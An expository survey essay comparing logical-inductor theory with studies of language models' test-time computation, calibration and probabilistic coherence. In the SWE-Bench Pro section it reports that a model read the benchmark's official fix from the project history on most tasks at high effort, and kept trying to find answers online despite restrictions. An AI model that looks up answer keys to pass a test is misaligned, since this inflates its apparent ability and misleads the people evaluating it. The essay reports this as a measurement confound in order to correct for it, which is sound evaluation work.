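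Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, also warns against choosing computations by how much they would reveal. Suppose an agent must guess two bits. The first is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a wrong guess loses 0.02. The second is 1 only a tenth of the time, but a wrong guess loses 1. Computing the first bit removes more uncertainty but is worth only 0.01, while computing the second is worth 0.1. Tuisov proves that the ratio between the two values can be arbitrarily large. However, if the possible losses are bounded, a computation that is expected to reveal very little cannot be worth much.

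### Whether a logical inductor could supply the probabilities

Bounded inductive rationality needs no probabilities, since a hypothesis can arrive at its promises in any way, but metareasoning relies on them heavily. Hay and colleagues define a joint probability distribution over the utilities of the actions and the results of all computations, which the agent updates by conditioning. This is reasonable for a simulation with random outcomes. For a known calculation, the agent would have to be logically omniscient to have such a distribution, so the net value of computing is never positive. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes Russell and Wefald's remark that time-limited estimates cannot obey the standard axioms, and observes that later attempts to axiomatise bounded rationality still used probabilities for unfinished computations.

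In practice the numbers come from experience. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) assumes that the agent can predict what a computation will do, for instance from statistics of earlier ones. Logical-inductor prices seem a more principled source, because they cover sentences about program outputs and do not assume omniscience. For the digit bet, the agent would need the price of "the program prints *even*" and the expected payoff of each action given either output. The output is the same whether or not the agent runs the program, so this calculation avoids the 5-and-10 problem.

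Metareasoning compares particular computations, but a logical inductor has only one option, which is to run for another day on whatever sentences its traders favour. A partial fix is possible because the existence proof works for any computable deductive process, including one that uses earlier prices to decide what to prove next. An agent could therefore use the prices to value several proof searches and have the deductive process run the best one first, provided that every theorem still appears eventually. This would guide the order in which theorems are proved, but not the far larger amount of computation spent setting prices.

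An agent that uses a logical inductor's prices to decide whether to run a computation can misjudge its value, because prices on a given day need not be coherent. Suppose the market expects a bet to pay 0.5, but expects it to pay 0.9 given either output of some program. If the agent could instead take a sure payment of 0.6, running the program seems to gain 0.3, although the agent should already have concluded that the bet is worth 0.9 or that the conditional prices are wrong. Such discrepancies are guaranteed to fade only in the long run. *ARCHES* notes that the theory also gives no usable estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a task.

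Metareasoning is also worthwhile only if it takes less computation than it saves. In the example with simulations, finding the optimal stopping rule takes a number of steps that grows only with 1/c², where c is the penalty for running one simulation. The logical induction algorithm's search for prices takes vastly more computation, so an agent that used it to decide whether to calculate a digit would nearly always do better to just calculate the digit.

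## Whether language models answer better when given more computation

Running a logical inductor takes far too much computation for anyone to watch its prices improve over a long series of days. Language models are easier to observe. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using numerical weights fixed during training. The computation it uses to answer a question, not counting training, is called inference-time compute. Researchers can vary this amount while keeping the model and question the same, and compare the answers.

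### Longer reasoning, more attempts and effort settings

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to use the extra computation. The model can write one long chain of reasoning before it answers, but then it can recover from an early mistake only by correcting itself later in the chain. It can write many complete answers, and a vote or a checker then picks one. Or a search program can score unfinished solutions, extend the promising ones and drop the rest.

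Early methods controlled the length of reasoning from outside the model. The s1 paper of January 2025 introduced "budget forcing", which *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) describes as cutting the reasoning short or appending words that make the model continue. Accuracy generally rose with the budget, but *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) adds that it rises only up to a point, after which the output becomes repetitive and less accurate. Snell and colleagues (2024) studied how to divide a budget among questions. Hariri and colleagues cite them as finding that matching the number of attempts to a question's difficulty can work better than using a fixed number.

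Many models now have an effort setting, with levels such as low, medium, high and max. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) explains that developers build these settings in different ways. During training, for example, Kimi K3's developers penalised solutions that exceeded a token budget, while Inkling's developers penalised every token at a rate that depended on the effort level. The same label can therefore stand for very different amounts of computation across model families, as *PetriBench* (2026) found by counting tokens, so effort levels are best compared within a single model.

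### What a larger budget shares with a later day

Giving a fixed language model more computation is the closest observable parallel to running a logical inductor for more days. A model answering a mathematics problem without tools gets no new information as it works, so if it does better with a larger budget, the extra computation must be responsible.

A language model that reasons for longer differs from a logical inductor in several ways. The inductor learns from its mistakes on earlier sentences and receives newly proved theorems each day. A model starts every question with the same weights and usually isn't told whether its reasoning is correct. The inductor also has to correct persistent errors because traders could otherwise exploit them. A model is under no such requirement, and its reasoning ends at some token limit.

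A high-effort run is also a new attempt under a different instruction, not a continuation of a low-effort run, and the model may take a different approach from the start. Interrupting a chain of reasoning to ask for an answer, then letting the original chain continue, comes closer to comparing one market on two days.

### Accuracy at rising effort

Sun and colleagues ran eight models at several effort levels each, on the same tasks with the same prompts. Two of their tests involve no tools. AIME 2026 has 30 competition mathematics problems, which each model attempted ten times per level. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, with four attempts each. The table gives the percentage of correct attempts for three of the models.

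| Model and test | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna, AIME | 25.3 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, AIME | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, AIME | 79.7 | 72.3 | 86.3 | 96.7 | 97.3 |
| GPT-5.6-luna, GPQA | 64.0 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 88.9 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, GPQA | 82.4 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, GPQA | 81.8 | 78.8 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 90.0 |

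On AIME, seven of the eight models did best at their highest effort setting, counting one tie. The gains shrank as effort rose, partly because accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent. GPT-5.6-luna gained 50 percentage points between no reasoning and low effort but only 2 between high and extra high. Out of 300 attempts, it got about 224 wrong with no reasoning, then 73, 44, 16 and 10 as effort increased. Each step removed more than a third of the remaining errors, so extra computation still helped at the highest setting.

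Gains also level off in other evaluations. The independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 at five effort levels on an index that combines many tests. The score rose from 58 at low effort to 66 at max, while output tokens rose elevenfold. The last step, from extra high to max, added one point and raised the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76. An older model answered some requests that safety filters had flagged, producing about 4 percent of the tokens. In its developer's own tests, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) improved steadily with effort on reasoning and software tasks, with the largest gains at low to middle budgets.

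A higher effort setting does not help on every question. When Sun and colleagues raised Inkling from low to medium effort on GPQA, it solved 21 questions it had not solved at low effort, but failed all four attempts at five it had solved. In a separate test with repeated runs, such reversals were about as common as expected from chance alone. Reversals are also compatible with good reasoning, since a logical inductor's prices can become more accurate on average while moving away from the truth on some sentences.

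The effect of effort on a model's score can depend on whether the model keeps its earlier work. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores at six effort levels in two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next.

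| Effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When its reasoning was preserved, the model had almost no room to improve with higher effort. It also gets new observations as it plays the games, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of thinking as well as AIME does.

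### Votes, checkers and answers nobody can check

The value of many attempts depends on how the final answer is chosen. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model makes eleven independent attempts.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Majority of eleven is right | At least one of eleven is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 25% | 99.6% |
| 20% | 1% | 91% |

With a perfect checker, accuracy equals the value in the last column, so extra attempts always help. Voting favors the answer the model is most likely to give, so if that answer is wrong, more attempts make the vote more likely to be wrong.

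Real checkers are often imperfect. Hariri and colleagues point out that as the number of attempts grows, more wrong answers reach a checker that sometimes accepts them. If a learned scoring model picks the best attempt, a large enough pool may contain an answer that scores well because of a flaw in the scoring, and accuracy can then fall. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra computation works best when the attempts are diverse and can be reliably evaluated or combined.

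The AIME gains in the earlier table did not need a checker, because the examiner has the answer key and the model doesn't. More effort also seems to help on work that has no answer key. The Decoder reported Artificial Analysis's results on a test of knowledge work, which rates outputs on correctness, analysis and presentation. Claude Opus 5 reached an Elo rating of 1470 at medium effort and 1720 at max effort. Under the usual Elo formula, the max version would win about 81 percent of direct comparisons with the medium one. The rating could rise partly because the work is better presented, and the gain can't be compared in size with the one on AIME because the two tests have no common scale.

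Extra computation helps more clearly with reasoning than with recall. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that extra effort kept improving results for much longer on AIME than on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on recall. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that more thinking did not help on questions that depend on factual knowledge. Thinking longer can't reveal a fact the model never learned, just as it can't reveal how an unseen coin landed.

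### Tasks on which longer reasoning hurts

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) introduces tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned. In one, the prompt consisted of a statement that you have an apple and an orange, up to five irrelevant sentences about probabilities, and a question about how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right with little reasoning, but only about 85 to 90 percent with a lot of it. Other questions imitated famous puzzles. One included the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but the question was how many rooms there were. Models often recognised the puzzle and applied its complicated solution.

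Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on study hours, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. This shift mostly disappeared when the prompt included example students with their grades.

Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. They first asked for a larger or smaller budget, so a fall in accuracy can be attributed to the request. They then sampled five answers to each question without mentioning a budget and ranked them by length. When the questions included five irrelevant sentences, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 percent on the shortest answers to 30 percent on the longest, a pattern that did not appear when they set the budget. A chain of reasoning may be long because the model has already made a mistake, so the ranking does not show that cutting the long answers short would have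 improved them.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) used the same ranking on questions with and without distracting material. Without the distracting material, longer answers were more accurate on two benchmarks and less accurate on two others. With it, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark and for every model tested.

The 2025 study covered models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. There seems to be no published rerun of its tasks on the frontier models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether those models still fail them. On ordinary benchmarks, newer models sometimes do worse at a higher effort setting, but their scores don't decline steadily as effort increases. Claude Sonnet 5 scored lower on AIME and GPQA at low effort than with extended reasoning turned off, but it beat both scores at every higher level. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, Kimi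 K3 solved 80.9 percent of the tasks at high effort and 73.0 percent at max, but with 89 tasks and one run each, the difference could be chance. According to a correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, at high effort rather than max.

### Losing a right answer

Accuracy can appear to fall with longer reasoning when it is measured only on unfinished problems, even if no answer gets worse. Suppose a model is working on four problems and would answer three of them correctly if stopped now. If it finishes two of those three, accuracy on the unfinished problems drops from 75 to 50 percent.

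Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured how accuracy changes as six small open models reason for longer. Every 512 tokens, they copied each unfinished chain of reasoning and made the model answer at once from the copy, while the original continued. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on its unfinished chains fell by 4.4 points. The chains that kept running improved by 20.0 points, but easier problems finished and left the average, which lowered it by 24.4 points. Whenever accuracy on unfinished chains fell, this was the cause.

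They also tested directly how often a model abandons a correct answer. They took 379 points where a 1.5-billion-parameter model had the correct answer and ran four new continuations from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. The model kept its answer in all four continuations at 348 of the points, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, report much larger losses for models that reason about images. They made each model answer after every line of its reasoning. Stopping at the first correct answer, instead of letting the model finish, would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average. But only someone who already knows the answer can stop there, and the method also credits lucky guesses. A model that guessed at random between two options ten times would be right at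 least once 99.9 percent of the time. Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck isn't the main explanation, because models lost correct answers more often on free-form questions, which are harder to guess, than on multiple-choice ones. Even so, the 10-point estimate is an upper limit on what better stopping could achieve.

### Knowing when to stop

The decision to stop deliberating depends on two probabilities, which Zhou and colleagues call the commitment and the verdict. The commitment is the chance that the answer the model would give now is right. The verdict is the chance that its final answer will be right if it continues. If there is no penalty for using more tokens, the value of deliberation is the verdict minus the commitment.

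The verdict, an estimate of the chance that a chain of reasoning will end correctly, is not enough to decide whether to continue. An accurate verdict is a martingale whether continuing helps or hurts, so its movements can't be used to tell which. For example, two chains may each have a 50 percent chance of ending correctly, while the first chain's current answer has a 75 percent chance of being right and the second's has a 25 percent chance, so the model should stop the first and continue the second.

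In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence into a model's reasoning in which the model appeared to find an error and gave a wrong answer. If they then made the model answer at once, as a stopping rule based only on the current answer would have done, it was right only 32 percent of the time. If they let it continue, it was right 94 percent of the time, almost as often as without the insertion.

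Even perfect stopping would have improved these models' accuracy only slightly. A rule that used the right answers to stop each chain at its best point raised accuracy by 1.8 points for the smaller of the two main models and 2.5 for the larger, while saving 39 percent of the tokens. None of the tested rules that work without the right answers improved accuracy with less computation. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) lists many such rules, including ones based on the model's confidence, its internal states or a prediction of how much reasoning a question needs. The room for improvement might be different for larger models.

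Frontier models do not reliably match their spending to the difficulty of the task. Sun and colleagues found that, on tasks a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost on such tasks rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high. Turning reasoning off can also raise the cost. On the Terminal-Bench tasks it always solved, GPT-5.6-luna cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning as at low effort, and made an average of 21.5 calls instead of 5.4.

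When Sun and colleagues let models choose their own effort level from the task description, the choices were not consistently better than random ones. A simple rule that starts at the lowest level and retries at the highest only if a checker rejects the result did better. Compared with always using the highest level, this rule raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0 to 88.6 percent and cut its cost by 17 percent. But the rule cannot solve fewer tasks than that baseline in these comparisons, because it keeps every success from the first attempt and retries every failure at the highest level. It also needs a reliable checker, which many real tasks lack.

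### Thinking longer and looking up the answer

Comparing one model at different effort levels holds its weights fixed, so differences in training cannot explain the result. Comparisons between models can't rule this out. Claude Fable 5.1 at max effort scored 4 points higher than Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's index, but it was trained differently and used about 1.7 times as many output tokens, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Training may also affect comparisons within one model. Developers train models to be brief at low effort, so a poor score at that level may partly reflect how well the model learned to be brief.

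At higher effort, agents that use a computer may find more information as well as think more. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the project's stored history could contain the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and on 75.0 percent at extra high. Sun and colleagues therefore ran the same 44 tasks again with the history removed and internet access restricted. The table shows how many more or fewer tasks each model solved at its highest reasoning level than at its lowest.

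| Model | Original version | History removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | +20 | +4 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | +7 | +5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | +7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +11 | −3 |
| GLM-5.2 | +2 | −5 |
| Inkling | +21 | +13 |
| Kimi K3 | +12 | +7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +11 | +8 |

The gain from effort was smaller for every model once the models could no longer access the answers. Across all eight models, it fell from 91 tasks to 29. Most of the original gain may have come from reading somebody else's fix, which is an observation, rather than from calculations such as running a program to see what it does.

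The corrected figures may also understate how much thinking helps. At extra high effort, GPT-5.6-sol still tried to find the answer online on 68 percent of tasks, which used up part of its budget even though the restrictions blocked the attempts. The benchmark also counts any run that costs more than $5 as a failure, which penalises high effort. With one run per task, a difference of a few tasks for a single model means little.

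## Whether language models' stated probabilities behave like a logical inductor's prices

A language model usually answers more questions correctly when given more computation. But if it gets 90 of 100 questions right and claims to be certain of every answer, its stated probabilities don't show which ten are wrong. An agent deciding whether to act or keep thinking needs good probabilities as well as good answers. In the long run, a logical inductor's prices are calibrated and logically consistent with each other, and the inductor expects no net change in them. Researchers have tested language models for all three properties, though rarely on mathematics.

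Researchers can get a probability from a language model by asking it for a number, reading off the probability that it would write each possible answer, or having another model judge how confident its text sounds. These methods can give different results, so a finding about one kind of probability may not hold for another.

### Confidence at different reasoning lengths

The usual measure here is expected calibration error. It is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers across groups of answers with similar confidence, with more weight on larger groups. If a model's stated confidence is 90 percent on each of 100 questions and it gets 70 right, its expected calibration error is 0.20.

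In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems with numerical answers, and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Training | Accuracy, 7B | Calibration error, 7B | Accuracy, 30B | Calibration error, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| output format only | 76.1% | 0.208 | 75.1% | 0.137 |
| reward for correct answers | 78.9% | 0.211 | 83.3% | 0.162 |
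| reward for correct answers and for accurate confidence | 78.0% | 0.028 | 81.7% | 0.022 |

A model that gave every answer a probability of 1 would have a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers, which is 0.211 and 0.167 in the middle row. The models trained only for correct answers must therefore have given probabilities near 1 on almost every problem. The larger model's accuracy rose by 8 points, but its calibration got worse.

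A model can have a low calibration error even when its confidence barely distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. When Finlay and colleagues had the larger model state its confidence only before thinking, the calibration error was 0.023, but a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 51 percent of the time. The model had learned little beyond its average accuracy. With the training in the bottom row, the correct answer had higher confidence about 80 percent of the time.

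Unlike these results, *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) compares shorter with longer reasoning, but only on questions that a model answered wrongly at every reasoning level. On such questions the calibration error is the average stated confidence. The paper found that this rose by 7 points for OpenAI's o3-mini between low and high reasoning, and by 2 points for Claude.

A well-calibrated reasoner should instead become less confident in false claims, on average, as it thinks longer. Suppose it is 60 percent confident of each of 100 claims, and further thought will move its confidence to 40 percent for half of them and 80 percent for the rest. If it is calibrated throughout, 40 claims are false, 30 in the lower half and 10 in the upper. Its average confidence in the false claims falls from 60 percent to (30 × 40 + 10 × 80)/40 = 50 percent. However, questions that a model gets wrong at every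 level are an unusual selection, and its confidence on them doesn't show how well calibrated it is on the rest.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports a larger effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated how confident experts were in statements about the climate. On average, it overstated their confidence by 6 points without thinking and by 21.3 points with 384 tokens of thinking. On a second set of expert judgements, from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, the overstatement grew from 15.6 to 35.6 points. However, a model can't work out what a panel of experts concluded just by thinking, and the test measured the model's view of how strong the experts' evidence was, not its confidence in its own answers.

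Mathematics questions with pictures come closer to testing logical uncertainty. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tracked the probability that an 8-billion-parameter model gave to its eventual answer as it reasoned. This probability rose at a similar rate whether the answer was right or wrong, so on average the reasoning did not widen the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers.

Other studies suggest the opposite. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that, on tasks with several correct solutions, longer chains of reasoning went with lower confidence and better calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that models became better calibrated as they reasoned, but forcing them to reason for longer did not necessarily help. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that models were less accurate and less confident when their chains were long, as one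 would expect if hard questions lead to long chains. Small models' calibration error rose modestly past 10,000 tokens.

Results for numerical estimates are mixed too. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), the ranges models gave for health statistics contained the true value far less often than the intended 95 percent of the time, and more reasoning effort made no significant difference. *QuantSightBench* (2026) found that more reasoning effort generally improved models' forecast ranges, though only minimally for GPT-5.1.

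*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) argues most directly that long reasoning causes overconfidence, but it has the weakest evidence. The study tested an 8-billion-parameter model on 47 trick questions. It reports that calibration error falls from 0.104 to 0.015 as the reasoning budget grows, but also that average confidence is more than 25 points above accuracy at every budget. Calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the two results can't both be correct for the same answers.

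Training seems to matter more than the length of reasoning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) added a confidence-training stage before reinforcement learning. At a budget of 10,000 tokens, this cut calibration error from 22.71 to 10.97 percentage points with similar accuracy. A language model has no traders to correct its confidence, so the correction has to come from training.

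### Betting against a model's forecasts

A logical inductor has one price for each sentence on each day, but a language model may give incompatible probabilities for a claim and its negation, especially if asked about them in separate conversations. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) score such conflicts by the risk-free profit a trader could make by exploiting them.

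Their arbitrageur trades with a market maker that starts from the model's probabilities and lets traders move them. Moving the probability of an event from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if the event happens and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't, using natural logarithms. Suppose a model gives 50 percent to a claim and 60 percent to its negation. The arbitrageur's best move is to shift them to about 45 and 55 percent, which are consistent. The payoffs, in cents, are as follows.

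| | Moving the claim from 50% to 45% | Moving the negation from 60% to 55% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true | −10.6 | +11.7 | about +1 |
| Claim false | +9.6 | −8.6 | about +1 |

The score is therefore about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues count any set of forecasts that scores at least 0.01 as a failure. They tested models on ten rules, using questions from forecasting sites and others they generated from news articles. The table gives the share of failures on four of the rules for o1-mini, which was one of the best reasoning models at the time.

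| Rule | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation add up to 100% | 58% | 52% |
| Two wordings of a claim get the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| A claim is no more likely than what it implies | 27% | 18% |
| P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not-B) × P(not-B) | 47% | 45% |

The last rule, the law of total probability, requires today's probability to equal the average of the probabilities the reasoner would have after learning whether B is true. *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out that if a predictor violates this law, its answers depend on how one breaks a question down.

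Like the logical induction criterion, the score treats probabilities as prices and depends on what a trader could gain in the worlds that logic allows. But it is much closer to a classical Dutch book, because a single small guaranteed profit counts against the model. Under the logical induction criterion, a trader exploits a market only if its gains grow without limit. Paleka and colleagues' arbitrageur can't gain without limit, because the market maker raises the price of further bets as the arbitrageur trades.

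The checks are also too lenient in one respect. A forecaster that assigns 50 percent to every sentence passes the first, second and fourth rules in the table, but a trader would exploit those prices by buying one proved sentence after another.

Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that uses extra computation to ask a model several related questions, then returns the probability the arbitrageur would move to. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules it used, but didn't reliably make them more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

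Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested fifteen newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the next day's stock returns. They looked for the best combination of bets on all the stated probabilities, instead of checking one rule at a time, and capped the total stake at one unit. One model gave 40 percent to a small fall in a share price, 38.33 percent to a small rise, and 81.67 percent to one or the other. The first two add up to only 78.33 percent. An arbitrageur who buys a third of a contract on each small move and sells a third of a contract on the combination gains 0.011 whatever happens.

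The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Forecast accuracy varied much less, but the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. For GPT-OSS-120B, irrelevant remarks, such as the user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent, increased the profit, in some cases about tenfold. Asking about all fourteen events in a single query reduced the profit almost to zero. GPT-OSS-120B can therefore give coherent probabilities for related questions when it sees them together. A logical inductor's prices have to be coherent across its whole price table, although only in the long run.

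*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) draws on logical induction, but limits traders by the number of related claims they may combine instead of by running time. Against small models, bets on different formats of the same question, or on a claim and its negation, could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. Dragonevskiy attributes part of this to training on text by people who disagree. Suppose 80 percent of texts in one style come from people who assert a claim, but only 20 percent of texts in another style do. A perfect predictor of text then gives the claim a probability of 80 percent when the question is in the first style and 20 percent when it is in the second. A trader who sells a bet on the claim at 80 cents and buys one at 20 gains 60 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data would not change this, because the predictor already describes its training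 texts correctly. The argument may not apply to chat models, because developers train them further.

Dragonevskiy also trained models against such a trader. The trader's profits from claims and their negations fell about a hundredfold, but half of the runs ended with uninformative probabilities until he added a reward for calibration. Even then, his 7-billion-parameter model had low measured incoherence but near-maximal confidence on most questions. A model that is certain of a consistent set of claims can't lose to a Dutch book, even if the claims are false.

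### Predicting the change from the starting belief

If a reasoner expects no net change in its probabilities, its starting belief should not predict which way it will move. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this into a measurement. For many questions, they record a model's belief b at the start of its reasoning and the later change Δb, and fit the line

Δb = β₀ + β₁ × b.

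The score is the slope β₁, and the martingale property implies that it is 0. The table shows a pattern with a score of 0.1.

| Starting belief | Average later belief | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | −3 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 83% | +3 points |

He et al. call a positive score belief entrenchment, because reasoning tends to strengthen the model's initial opinion. If a market's prices behaved this way forever, a trader could buy claims at around 80 cents, sell them after more computation, and make 3 cents a share on average.

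They tested six models with three kinds of instruction on forecasting questions, on disputed opinions from an online forum, and on whether a conference would accept a paper. When a model reasoned by itself, scores were positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instruction and question type. The average was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. These figures are per reasoning step, so the effect over a full chain may be larger. Telling models to think critically hardly changed the average. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, and none differed significantly from zero.

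A positive score shows that the starting and later beliefs are inconsistent, but it doesn't show which is wrong. For example, a model that starts at 60 percent on claims that are true 90 percent of the time should become more confident. On forecasting questions, however, combinations with scores further from zero were also less accurate, which suggests that the later beliefs were wrong.

He and colleagues measured belief by having GPT-4o read each step and estimate how confident the model sounded, which leaves some doubt about their result. If models write cautiously at first and state a firm conclusion at the end, the score will be positive even if their underlying probabilities never change. Random error in the estimates can't explain the result, since overestimating the starting belief makes the later change look smaller, which lowers the score.

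Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, read the probabilities directly from the model, so they didn't need a judge. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. The model received no new evidence, but its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling. Putting five independently generated answers in the prompt largely removed the drift. A stable average is necessary for a martingale but not sufficient, because upward drift from some states could cancel downward drift from others.

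Entrenchment can also show up in a model's answers. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compared a model's immediate answers with its answers after full reasoning and found that the reasoning often reproduced a wrong immediate answer. Keeping a wrong answer can be coherent, because a reasoner may fail to find the mistake, but growing more confident in it without finding any support is a problem.

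New data can produce the opposite error, overreaction. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), a model forecast the next values of random series and revised its forecasts as new values came in. It overreacted, in that upward revisions tended to be followed by outcomes below the forecast. This tests whether the later belief deserves trust, which the martingale score does not. The conditional theorem about later prices implies that a logical inductor's later beliefs do deserve trust, at least by the inductor's own expectations.

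### What would count as a test

The theorems about logical inductors are mathematical results about any market that meets the criterion, so experiments on language models can't confirm or refute them. An experiment could at most test whether a particular model behaves like such a market, and finite data can't settle that. The criterion leaves any finite number of prices unconstrained, so o1-mini's failures on a few thousand checks don't rule out that it meets the criterion. Passing every check wouldn't show that a model meets it either, because a trader might start to exploit the model on later questions. The theorems also give no rate of improvement, so no particular calibration error or martingale score contradicts them.

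A language model with a fixed limit on its reasoning, and with its random choices fixed in advance, computes each answer in polynomial time. No logical inductor's prices can be computed that fast, so such a model cannot be a logical inductor. It is still an open question how closely models resemble one on the questions people give them.

The studies so far are poorly suited to answering this. Their questions about stock prices, elections and conference decisions involve empirical uncertainty, so a model may gain little by reasoning about them without new information. No published study seems to measure how well a model's starting confidence on mathematical questions predicts its later change. Finlay and colleagues come closest. They record confidence before and after thinking, but they report average changes for correct and incorrect answers, not how the change depends on the starting confidence.

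A better test would use questions that a program can generate endlessly and that can be answered by calculation alone, such as the middle digit of the product of two eight-digit numbers. The model would work without tools. At regular intervals, researchers would copy its unfinished reasoning, as Zhou and colleagues did, and use the copy to prompt the model for the probability of each of the ten digits. These probabilities should add up to 1, and at every interval, digits given a 30 percent probability should be correct about 30 percent of the time. A digit's starting probability should not predict how that probability changes, and the change should not predict the remaining error.

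A test of whether a language model's stated probabilities behave like a logical inductor's prices would need to show the model the answers to earlier problems, since a logical inductor sees them too. Researchers could fix a list of simple traders in advance, let them bet at the model's stated probabilities, and record each one's gains. If a trader's gain kept growing in proportion to the number of problems while its possible loss stayed limited, the model would be failing to learn a pattern that a logical inductor eventually learns. Gains that levelled off would be weaker evidence that the model behaves like a logical inductor, since the test covers only the traders on the list.

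Some of these tests don't require knowing the right answers. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) shows how to use only the revisions in a series of forecasts of one event to test whether the series is calibrated. Similarly, one could ask a model for the probability that an open conjecture is true, using several reasoning budgets, repeat this for hundreds of conjectures, and see whether the first probability predicts the direction of later changes.
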